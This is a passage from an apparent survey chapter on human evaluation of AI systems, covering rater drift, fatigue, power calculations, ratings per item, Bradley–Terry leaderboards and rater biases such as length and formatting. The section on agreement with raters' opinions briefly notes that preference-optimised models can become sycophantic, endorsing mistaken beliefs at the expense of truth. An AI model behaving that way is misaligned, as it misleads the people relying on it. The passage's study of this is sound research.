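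Repeated ratings help to explain why raters disagree. If two raters contradict each other about as often as each contradicts their own earlier answers, carelessness or indecision may fully explain the disagreement. If each is consistent and they still disagree, they hold different views, and working more carefully will not make them agree.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a very subjective question. Two of the authors read 1,000 sentences from research papers, many of them probably written with AI, and marked whether the phrase "rather than" annoyed them in each. They did not know which paper a sentence came from. The sentences came in two batches, and in each batch 40 early sentences reappeared later under new identifiers.

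When each rater labeled 80 sentences a second time, one gave the same label to 61 (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The two raters matched each other on 74% of all the sentences. If they had shared the same views and differed only through inconsistency of this size, they would have matched on roughly 80%. With only 80 repeats each, that gap could be chance. The evidence that their views differed is clearer for the sentences that annoyed them. One rater found 91 annoying and the other 66, but only 19 annoyed both. Each rater was far more consistent about this label than the pair were with each other, so this disagreement mostly reflects a difference in taste.

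The second rater's standards may also have drifted. This rater found 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, a difference of about two standard errors. In a later session with new sentences, the second rater's figure fell to 5.0% from 8.3% for the first two batches together, while the first rater's rose from 11.5% to 17.9%. Both raters expected the newer papers to annoy them more, and they labelled the second batch after analysing the first, so what they had learned may have affected their later labels.

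Labels can change much more over several months. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment with one of seven functions, such as "preparation", "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

| Myth | Kappa for where segments begin | Kappa for their functions |
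|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the low figures on the right. But many of the changes were small. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same functions in the same order but started each one a segment earlier or later. Kappa counts every line between the two starting points as a full disagreement. The results come from one person doing an interpretive task with no correct answer, so they are a poor guide to how much a doctor's verdict on a chatbot's advice would change. But they show that a rater can be consistent about one part of a judgment and inconsistent about another, so a single consistency figure may hide the weaker part.

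Repeated safety ratings are even rarer. Aroyo and colleagues had 19 people rate chatbot conversations again after four months, and some contradicted their earlier answers.

### Fatigue and batch effects

Four of the ten researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues mentioned fatigue as a cause of honest mistakes. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues looked for signs of fatigue in the labels in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). Three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500.

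Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop between the fourth and fifth. This version of kappa corrects for chance in the same way as Bennett's S. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention but does not show the decline. Agreement had little relation to the length of a tweet or how fast the students worked.

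Two of the students also gave the same label to more tweets in a row over time, with the average run rising from about 1.5 tweets at the start to up to 1.9 by the end. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of labelling without much attention. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because with the dataset's overall mix of labels, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 even if the students read every one carefully. If positive tweets were rarer in the later batches, the expected runs would be longer still.

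The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of where the boundaries between labels lie. But the students labelled the early batches within about a day of each other, while they labelled the last batch over a period of weeks near the end of the semester. The table therefore partly repeats the difference between early and late batches.

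The near-perfect agreement in the top row, on 901 tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute, could also mean that they sat together and compared answers. They were supposed to work independently, and independent raters would probably have disagreed more, because the line between negative and neutral tweets is often ambiguous. The study has no evidence on whether they compared answers. If they did, the early agreement was too high, and the later decline is partly a return to independent judgment.

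Statistical models can account for some of these effects. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) extends the many-facet Rasch model so that a rater's ability to tell good work from bad can change during a session and the previous case can affect the next score. Fitting such a model requires a record of the order in which each rater saw the items, which evaluators can easily keep but seldom publish.

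### Designs that detect drift

Evaluators can plan for drift by deciding in advance who rates what, and when.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping raters in every batch | One rater moving relative to another | Drift that the raters share |
| Hidden repeats within a batch | Inconsistency, and drift during that batch | Changes between batches |
| Anchor items, old outputs mixed into new batches | Each rater's drift since the first rating, including shared drift | Errors that were there from the start |

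Overlapping raters are the easiest to arrange. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on all batches. Evaluators can then estimate the difference in severity between raters within each batch before they look at any trend. Having both raters score the same outputs is better, because the comparison then doesn't depend on whether one got harder cases.

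If nobody stays for the whole project, overlapping reviewers can still connect the first batch to the last, but each change of reviewer adds error. The difference between Zara's two reviewers, estimated from a single batch, typically had a standard error of about 0.1. Four changes of reviewer, each with one shared batch, would give a combined standard error of √4 × 0.1 = 0.2, as large as the biggest change around any of Zara's updates.

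Hidden repeats add little work: the 40 that Zamaraeva and colleagues put into each batch increased the workload by less than a tenth. But these repeats could not have revealed the second rater's change between batches, because each appeared in the same batch as its original. There were also too few of them, since a rise from 5.6% to 10.0% changes only three or four labels in 80. Evaluators must also choose how long to wait before repeating an item. After a few minutes a rater may remember the first answer, and after a year the rater's views may really have changed. Harvey and colleagues note that there is no agreed practice on this.

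Anchor items could have tested the assumption that Zara's reviewers did not drift together. Suppose the company had mixed 100 recordings from March and April into reviewer A's August batch. If her standards had not changed, her average for those recordings would have been about the same as in the spring. Even if her second score for a recording were unrelated to her first, the standard error of the change in her average would have been √2 × 0.89 / √100 = 0.13, where 0.89 is the standard deviation between interviews. Drift that explained the whole rise of 0.53 would therefore have been easy to detect. The company paid its reviewers roughly $13 per recording, so the check would have cost about $1,300.

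Anchors work only if raters treat them like any other item. A reviewer might recognise an old recording from Zara's earlier voice, and raters will learn the expected answers if a company uses the same anchors every month. Drawing new anchors from each past batch reduces this risk.

When evaluators don't need results immediately, they can collect outputs from the whole period and then have people rate them in random order. Zamaraeva and colleagues mixed sentences from 2019 and 2026 in random order within each batch. If a rater becomes more easily annoyed along the way, this affects the ratings for both years similarly, so the comparison between them remains largely valid.

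## How many raters, items and comparisons are needed

The number of ratings a study needs depends mainly on how small a difference it has to detect. In the simplest case, two chatbots answer the same set of distinct prompts, and a different rater picks the better answer to each. If the chatbots are equally good, each should win about half of the comparisons, so the study needs enough comparisons to tell a real lead from luck.

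### Two systems and independent comparisons

Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. They also commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. If the better chatbot's true win rate is p, the number of comparisons required is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 60%, the numerator is (0.980 + 0.412)² = 1.94, and dividing by 0.1² gives 194 comparisons. For 55%, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator falls to 0.05², so halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, to 783.

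An evaluator who collects 100 comparisons will fail to detect a true win rate of 55% about five times in six. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) warns against treating that failure as proof that two systems are equal. Lee examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes each, six were within ten points of an even split. The median distance from an even split in those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect with 90% power.

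The evidence that curated prompts reduce the number of ratings needed is weak. Lee suggests that evaluators with small budgets use them, arguing that a curated set such as the benchmark MT-Bench produces clearer winners. For models compared on both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, win rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, but the leads were no larger. The median lead was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, and near-ties were about equally common.

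These counts exclude ties. If raters call 30% of the pairs a tie and the evaluator discards those pairs, it takes about 280 comparisons to get 194 usable ones.

### The cost of rater error

Rater error shrinks the lead that a study has to detect, just as errors in gold labels shrink the differences between systems' scores. If a new chatbot's answer really is better on 60% of prompts and raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, its expected win rate is

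0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56

The study then needs 543 comparisons instead of 194.

| Share of prompts on which the new chatbot is better | Comparisons with perfect raters | Win rate if raters are right 80% of the time | Comparisons with those raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62% | 134 |
| 60% | 194 | 56% | 543 |
| 55% | 783 | 53% | 2,178 |

Rater error shrinks every lead to 0.6 of its true size, so the number of comparisons needed in every row rises by a factor of about 2.8 (1/0.6²). Extra comparisons can make up for random errors but not for errors that raters share.

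The evaluator could instead have three raters judge each pair and take the majority vote. The majority would be right 89.6% of the time, the win rate would be 57.9%, and the study would need 311 pairs. But that requires 933 judgments, compared with 543 when each pair has one rater. If new pairs cost little, it is cheaper to use more pairs with one rater for each.

### Ratings that are not independent

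Ten people who each judge 50 pairs supply 500 comparisons but fewer than 500 independent pieces of evidence, because each person's tastes carry over from pair to pair. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective number = total comparisons / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between raters. A ρ of 0.05 sounds negligible. With an average win rate of 60%, it means that individual raters' win rates have a standard deviation of 11 points. The 500 comparisons are then worth about 145 independent ones.

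Ten such raters would have to judge 615 pairs each, or 6,150 in all, to provide the equivalent of 194 independent comparisons. Fifty such raters could do it with five pairs each. No matter how many pairs ten raters judge, their comparisons can never be equivalent to more than 10/0.05 = 200 independent ones.

The same formula applies to items, with m as the number of ratings per item. If a chatbot gets a date wrong in one answer, all 20 people who rate that answer may mark it down, so their 20 ratings are mostly evidence about a single mistake.

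TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, has 92 pairs. For a model that scores 60%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or ±10 points. The benchmark has an 80% chance of distinguishing a model from guessing if the model's true accuracy is about 64%. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they are drawn from only 50 proposals, four of which appear in ten pairs each. A model that misjudges one of these four can lose up to 11 points. If the 92 pairs provide only as much information as 50 independent pairs, the margin is ±14 points.

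### More items or more raters per item

With money for 1,000 ratings, an evaluator can have one person rate each of 1,000 items or ten people rate each of 100 items. Researchers have compared such designs by simulation, and their recommendations range from one to 100 ratings per item.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) favour one rating per document over two ratings on half as many documents, because it gave consistently more stable results. In their data, 15 systems translated 181 documents from English to German and 13 did so from English to Chinese, and three professional translators marked the errors in every output. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured stability by how often a repeat of a study would preserve the direction of every significant difference in the original.

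Averaging over documents removed much of the disagreement between the translators who served as raters. Two English–Chinese raters' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they had both rated. For German, giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment.

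Riley and colleagues had three ratings per output, so they could compare only one rating per output with two. They also measured whether repeating a study would produce the same ranking, which does not show whether the ranking is right.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including five ratings for each of 107,620 social media comments, and used the distributions to generate artificial ratings in any quantity. They also simulated two models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B drew from a slightly distorted one. A should do better on a sound test, so they looked for the combination of number of items and ratings per item that showed this most clearly.

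For comparisons based on how far each model's average answer was from the average human rating, more ratings per item helped, sometimes up to 100 within a fixed budget. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference. For comparisons based on the number of items on which one model was closer than the other to the human ratings, more items and fewer ratings per item worked better.

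### Why many ratings per item can help

Measuring each item precisely can matter when comparing models. Suppose model A always predicts the population's average toxicity rating for a comment exactly, while model B's prediction is always 0.2 points too high. Individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point. With five raters per comment, the human average has a standard error of 0.45 points, and B's average distance from it exceeds A's by only 0.035 points. With 100 raters per comment, the gap grows to 0.12 points.

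If the evaluator can collect 1,000 ratings, the gap is 2.7 standard errors from zero with five raters on each of 200 comments, and 3.5 with 100 raters on each of ten comments. The second design is better here only because B makes the same error on every comment. If B did well on some comments and badly on others, ten comments would be too few to estimate its average error.

This weakness affects the published simulations too. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for categorical ratings, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reveal a substantial simulated fault. For DICES-350, the collection of chatbot conversations with over 100 safety ratings each, the best number of ratings per conversation was one if the evaluator compared each model with the majority vote, but 80 if the comparison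 was with the full distribution of votes.

The design with 80 ratings per conversation used 500 ratings in total, so it covered only about six conversations. For a set of job-related tweets, one measure did best with 500 ratings of a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulator because it gives the worse model the same kind of fault on every item. Six conversations are too few to justify choosing a chatbot, whatever the p-value.

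The simulated models also give as many answers per item as there are human ratings, so part of the benefit of more ratings per item comes from averaging out the models' own randomness. An evaluator who collects ratings of one fixed answer from each model doesn't get that part of the benefit.

### Keeping the same raters across items

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption by resampling the real ratings in DICES-350 in two ways. They either drew new raters for each conversation or drew one panel and used its ratings of every conversation, so that a strict rater was strict across all of them.

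On one measure, the average distance from the human ratings, the best number of ratings per conversation was 40 with separate raters and 100 with a single panel. The total stayed at 1,000 ratings, so the number of conversations fell from 25 to ten. The change was similar for a set of toxic comments, which the original raters had labelled in batches of 20, when the simulation kept each batch's raters together. The best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings rose from 500 to 1,000.

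The exact optimum is less certain than these figures suggest. Each p-value came from 1,000 simulated repetitions, so a p-value of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.005, enough to change the ranking of designs that perform similarly. When Pandita and colleagues made the worse model's fault smaller, the best number on DICES rose only from 80 to 100, the largest number tested, but the total rose from 1,000 ratings to 2,500. The more dependable finding is that studies that ignore repeated raters underestimate how much data they need.

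When a single panel rates every conversation, the number of ratings per conversation equals the number of people in the study, so the simulation can't show whether the benefit comes from more ratings or more people. The formula for repeated raters suggests that the number of people matters a great deal, and an evaluator can recruit more people without giving every conversation 100 ratings.

### Why the recommendations differ

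The table gives the best design in each simulation. The total is the smallest tested that produced a significant result, except in the translation study.

| Study | Data | Measure | Ratings per item | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Translations | Ranking by average error score | 1 (compared with 2) | Various |
| *Forest vs Tree* | DICES-350 | Match with the majority vote | 1 | 1,000 |
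| *Forest vs Tree* | DICES-350 | Match with the whole split of votes | 80 | 500 |
| Pandita and colleagues | DICES-350, separate raters | Distance from the human ratings | 40 | 1,000 |
| Pandita and colleagues | DICES-350, one panel | Distance from the human ratings | 100 | 1,000 |

Much of the conflict arises because the researchers wanted to know different things. When an evaluator ranks systems by average quality, errors on single items largely cancel out, so new items help more than extra ratings of the same items. Testing whether a model reproduces the range of human opinion takes more than one or two ratings per item, because the evaluator must first know that range. When the decision is about a single reply, extra items don't help. Estimating to within ten percentage points the share of people who consider the reply unsafe takes about 96 independent raters.

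Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this research for a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks* and write that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. This is reasonable advice for measuring the range of opinion, but it is too strong as a general rule, because their own results favour more items over more raters when the standard is a majority vote.

The best number of ratings per conversation can also depend on the statistical criterion. For the split of votes in DICES-350, 80 ratings per conversation gave the lowest p-value at a total of 500 ratings, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval. Two studies also reached different answers for agreement with the majority vote on DICES-350. *Forest vs Tree* found one rating per conversation best, with a total of 1,000, while the 2026 study found 40 best, with a total of 5,000. *Forest vs Tree* drew ratings from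 a fitted distribution, the 2026 study resampled real ratings, and they added faults to the worse model in different ways. An evaluator should check either study's number against ratings from their own task before using it.

### Ranking many systems

A leaderboard with 100 models has 4,950 possible pairs, too many to compare each one thoroughly. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, combines the comparisons by giving every system one score, β. The probability that system i beats system j is

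P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Software finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. The model can then predict the result for two systems that were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumes that a single scale of strength describes all the systems. If C is unusually good at the prompts where A is weak, the prediction will be wrong.

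*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the website of that name, now called Arena, applied the Bradley–Terry model to about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Leaderboards usually multiply the model's scores by about 174 to match the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate and a 10-point lead to 51.4%. Detecting the 10-point lead with 80% power would take about 9,500 direct comparisons.

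A model's score is uncertain because a different sample of votes would have given a different result. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new samples from the recorded votes, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. Chiang and colleagues instead chose "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry curve doesn't fit the votes exactly. For a model facing well-measured opponents of similar strength, the 95% interval is roughly ±680/√n points, where n is its number of votes. That is about ±22 points after 1,000 votes and ±8 after 8,000. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes for a place on the leaderboard.

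Arena uses these intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above its upper bound. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above its lower bound.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1492–1508 | 1–2 |
| B | 1490 | 1482–1498 | 1–2 |
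| C | 1470 | 1462–1478 | 3 |

Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If B scored 1487, its interval would still overlap A's, but A's lead would be 2.25 standard errors, which is significant by the usual test.

Ranks need their own methods because resampling tends to separate models that are actually tied. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were tied, while intervals built from tests between each pair of models did so 98% of the time. The paper also distinguishes a model's rank on tasks already in the leaderboard from its likely rank on a new task. A company choosing a model for its own work needs to know the likely rank on a new task, which it can't learn by collecting more votes on the existing mix of prompts.

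The usual intervals also treat votes as independent. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which fits Bradley–Terry scores to automated judges' verdicts, acknowledges that comparisons sharing a prompt may not be independent. This matters little on Chatbot Arena, because visitors seldom type the same prompt, and Lee found that allowing for shared prompts left the standard errors almost unchanged. Lee did not group the votes by voter, but the average user had cast fewer than three, according to Chiang and colleagues' figures. Dependence is probably a bigger problem in a company's own evaluation, where a few employees may judge the same hundred prompts for every new model.

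### What more votes cannot fix

Arena's *FAQ* says that more votes make the leaderboard "more reliable and representative". More votes do make it more reliable, because they narrow the confidence intervals, but they make it more representative only if the new voters and prompts resemble the wider population better than the old ones did. For example, a million more votes from software developers would do little to help a hospital choose a model for patients' questions.

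Extra votes also leave shared errors in place, such as a preference for long or well-formatted answers.

Selection can also distort the scores, because Arena lets companies test several variants of an unreleased model before choosing one to publish. If a company tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 17 points through luck alone. New votes can remove this error, and Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. But if the variants really differ, the company can still pick the one Arena's visitors like best, and that advantage may not carry over to other users.

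### From a pilot to a design

A pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons is too small to show how many more a study needs, although Lee recommends using one to estimate the lead and calculate that number. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in 50 comparisons leads to a plan for 731 comparisons, but the 95% interval around that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. Fewer than 70 comparisons would be enough if the true win rate were 70%, and no number would be enough if it were 50%.

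It is safer to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would change a decision, and to use the pilot to estimate the variances. For this, several raters must score both systems' outputs on the same items, and each rater must score many items. The evaluator can then estimate three quantities from the difference between the two systems' scores:

- item variance, or how much the true difference changes from item to item
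- rater variance, or how much raters differ in their average preference for one system
- residual variance, or how much ratings of the same item still differ after allowing for the raters' average preferences

Prices matter too. If creating an item costs c_item and each rating of it costs c_rating, the cheapest number of ratings per item is about

√((c_item / c_rating) × (residual variance / item variance))

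This helps explain the translation result. Riley and colleagues counted only the cost of ratings, which in effect makes new items free. Under the formula, the best number of ratings per item is then always one, the minimum.

Suppose the pilot gives an item variance of 0.3 and a residual variance of 0.9 on a five-point scale. An item costs $20 because an expert has to write it, and rating both systems' outputs on it costs $5. The formula gives √(4 × 3) = 3.5 ratings per item. To detect a difference of 0.2 points with 80% power, the evaluator would need:

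| Ratings per item | Items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | $5,900 |
| 3 | 118 | $4,130 |
| 10 | 77 | $5,390 |

If an item cost only $1, the formula would give 0.8, and one rating per item would be best.

The table leaves out rater variance, whose effect depends on how many people take part. If raters' average preferences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a design with three ratings per item needs 147 items with 40 raters, but 548 with only ten. The pilot should therefore include as many raters as the evaluator can afford. Even with ten raters in the pilot, the 95% interval for the rater variance runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it, so it makes sense to plan for a value above the estimate.

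The calculation is a D study with prices added, and it works for average scores. For other measures, the evaluator can use the pilot data to simulate candidate designs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) did this before asking crowd workers to judge explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. At $0.004 per rating and about $0.70 per explanation, one or two raters per input worked best in a test run, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. They chose two raters and 90 inputs per neuron, with an expected error of 12% to 16%.

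## Experiments on what biases raters

More ratings cannot remove an error that raters share, so evaluators usually look for such errors with experiments. They keep the quality of an answer fixed, change something that should not matter, such as the answer's length or its supposed author, and check whether the ratings change. The average change across all raters is the shared part of the bias. Some raters' ratings change more than others', or in the opposite direction, and these differences average out.

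### Length

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions on how deep, precise and complete to be. Practising lawyers compared the documents in pairs and preferred the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. But the higher-quality document was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so lawyers who simply preferred long documents would also have appeared to judge quality well.

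To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept the better document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the better memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The better document's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, with a 95% interval for the fall of 11 to 41 points. A simple model splits the original lead into two parts:

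win rate before = 50% + quality + length

win rate after = 50% + quality − length

Solving these gives 7.0 points for quality and 13.3 for length, so about two thirds of the original lead was associated with length. This split is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for quality's share of the lead.

A bigger panel would make the problem worse. If every lawyer had a 43.7% chance of choosing the better document, a majority of 101 lawyers would choose it only about 10% of the time.

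The new versions may have been better, though, because a longer memo can cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. In that case, part of the 13.3 points reflects good judgment. But in the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-quality document about equally often whether the difference in length was small or large (64% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps, 66% in the quarter with the largest). This suggests that they may have noticed which document was longer without paying much attention to what the extra words added.

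### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

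The effect of assertiveness on raters is a clearer case of bias than the effect of length, because a confident tone cannot make a false statement true. The bias is also shared among the crowdworkers, since it appears in their overall error rates. The reference labels are the weak point, because they came from people who expected assertiveness to have an effect.

A single change in style can sway raters in the same direction on some qualities and divide them on others. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had polished. They tended to find the polished versions clearer and more exciting. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some raters clearly favoured the human originals and others strongly preferred the polished texts. Adding raters would average out much of this disagreement, but not the shared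 tendency to find polished texts clearer and more exciting.

### Style adjustment on public leaderboards

Visitors to public leaderboards vote on whatever the models happen to write, so nobody holds quality fixed. The operators adjust for style statistically instead. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. In simplified form:

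log odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

The software estimates the models' scores, β, together with γ, the link between style and votes. Each model's β then reflects how it would do against an opponent whose answer had the same style. Arena reports that after this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

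In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the features, and the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for loading time.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to Compar:IA, a leaderboard backed by the French government. Their fullest model covered 127,092 votes and 13 style features. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after controlling for the other features and for the AI models that wrote the answers. The figure was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Lists were clearly associated with winning when the statistical model included only formatting, but not when it also included length and language.

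These effects are small in a single vote, since 11% higher odds turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. Those odds add 400 × log₁₀(1.11) ≈ 18 points on the Elo scale, which can be enough to overtake many models when scores are close. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

Compar:IA now adjusts its rankings for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without the adjustment and first with it, while Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th.

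### Whether good presentation is part of quality

Raters may be right to reward a clear layout, because it helps people use an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. A detailed answer may also need more words. If layout or length does make an answer better, adjusting for style removes some real quality along with the bias. Arena acknowledges the same problem with its adjustment for tone, since positive answers may also be better.

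Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting a leaderboard for formatting brings it closer to benchmarks that don't depend on votes, as it should if style is only a distraction. The adjustment slightly lowered the leaderboard's correlation with all seven benchmarks they checked. The correlation with the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the changes was clearly different from zero, and each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models. GPT-5.3's first place in the adjusted ranking looks plausible, but there is no good evidence that this ranking is a better guide to ability than the unadjusted one.

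An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would prepare four versions of each answer, with or without a planted factual error and with or without formatting, and show each version to different raters. The raters would also take a short test on what they had read. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji have already used deliberately flawed answers to study human judgments.

| Effect of adding formatting | Interpretation |
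|---|---|
| Raters like the answer more and understand it better | Formatting is part of quality |
| Raters like the answer more but understand it no better | Formatting is a matter of taste |
| Raters miss more of the planted errors | Formatting biases judgments of accuracy |

More than one of these could be true. Bold headings might help people follow a correct answer and also make them less suspicious of a wrong one. To test the effect of length, the researchers could compare an original answer with two longer versions, one padded with repetition and the other extended with useful detail. If raters preferred the padded version to the original, they would be rewarding length itself.

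In Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of each model's answers. But people chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

### Agreement with the rater's own opinion

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. Some of the evidence that raters reward it is indirect. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that optimising models for human preferences can lead to sycophancy at the expense of truth. That finding does not show how often raters choose an agreeable answer over a correct one.

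Whether averaging helps depends on how raters' opinions are distributed. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time when it agrees with their opinion and 40% when it doesn't. If half of them hold a mistaken belief, average accuracy is 60% and a large panel will usually be right. If nine in ten hold it, average accuracy is 44% and a large panel will usually be wrong. A varied panel therefore protects against this bias on questions that divide people, but not when a misconception is widely shared.

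A direct test of whether raters favor answers they agree with would record their opinions before showing everyone the same pair of answers, one on each side of the question. Differences in answer quality then could not explain why raters on one side judged the pair differently from raters on the other. People with mistaken beliefs may be worse judges generally, so the test would also need questions on which the other group is mistaken.

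### Who the rater thinks did the work

Teachers corrected an unfairly harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student exercise already scored 5 out of 10 and gave their own score. Each teacher was randomly told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grader. A checklist marked each of the exercise's five parts right or wrong, so the fair score was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four parts right, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with only one part right, which deserved a 2.

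| Existing score | Average distance from fair score: colleague | Average distance from fair score: AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh scores, the difference is 22% of the distance under the colleague's label after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. There was no clear effect for lenient scores, but the interval is wide enough to include one as large as the effect for harsh scores. A combined analysis did find that the AI label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores.

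The existing score probably mattered more than its label. Even with the checklist in front of them, the teachers gave scores that were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair score. A similar bias toward the existing score is likely when people review an automated judge's scores, and evaluators can avoid it by collecting the human scores first.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mainly to the teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. The estimated effect was larger among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. If those differences are real, a mixed panel would reduce the bias, but its ratings would still show the average shift.

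Labels can also make AI involvement more attractive. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people chose between research abstracts that were written by humans, edited by a language model or written entirely by one. The edited abstract was chosen by 55% of people who knew which was which, but there were no significant differences between the three when people had to guess.

### Halo effects

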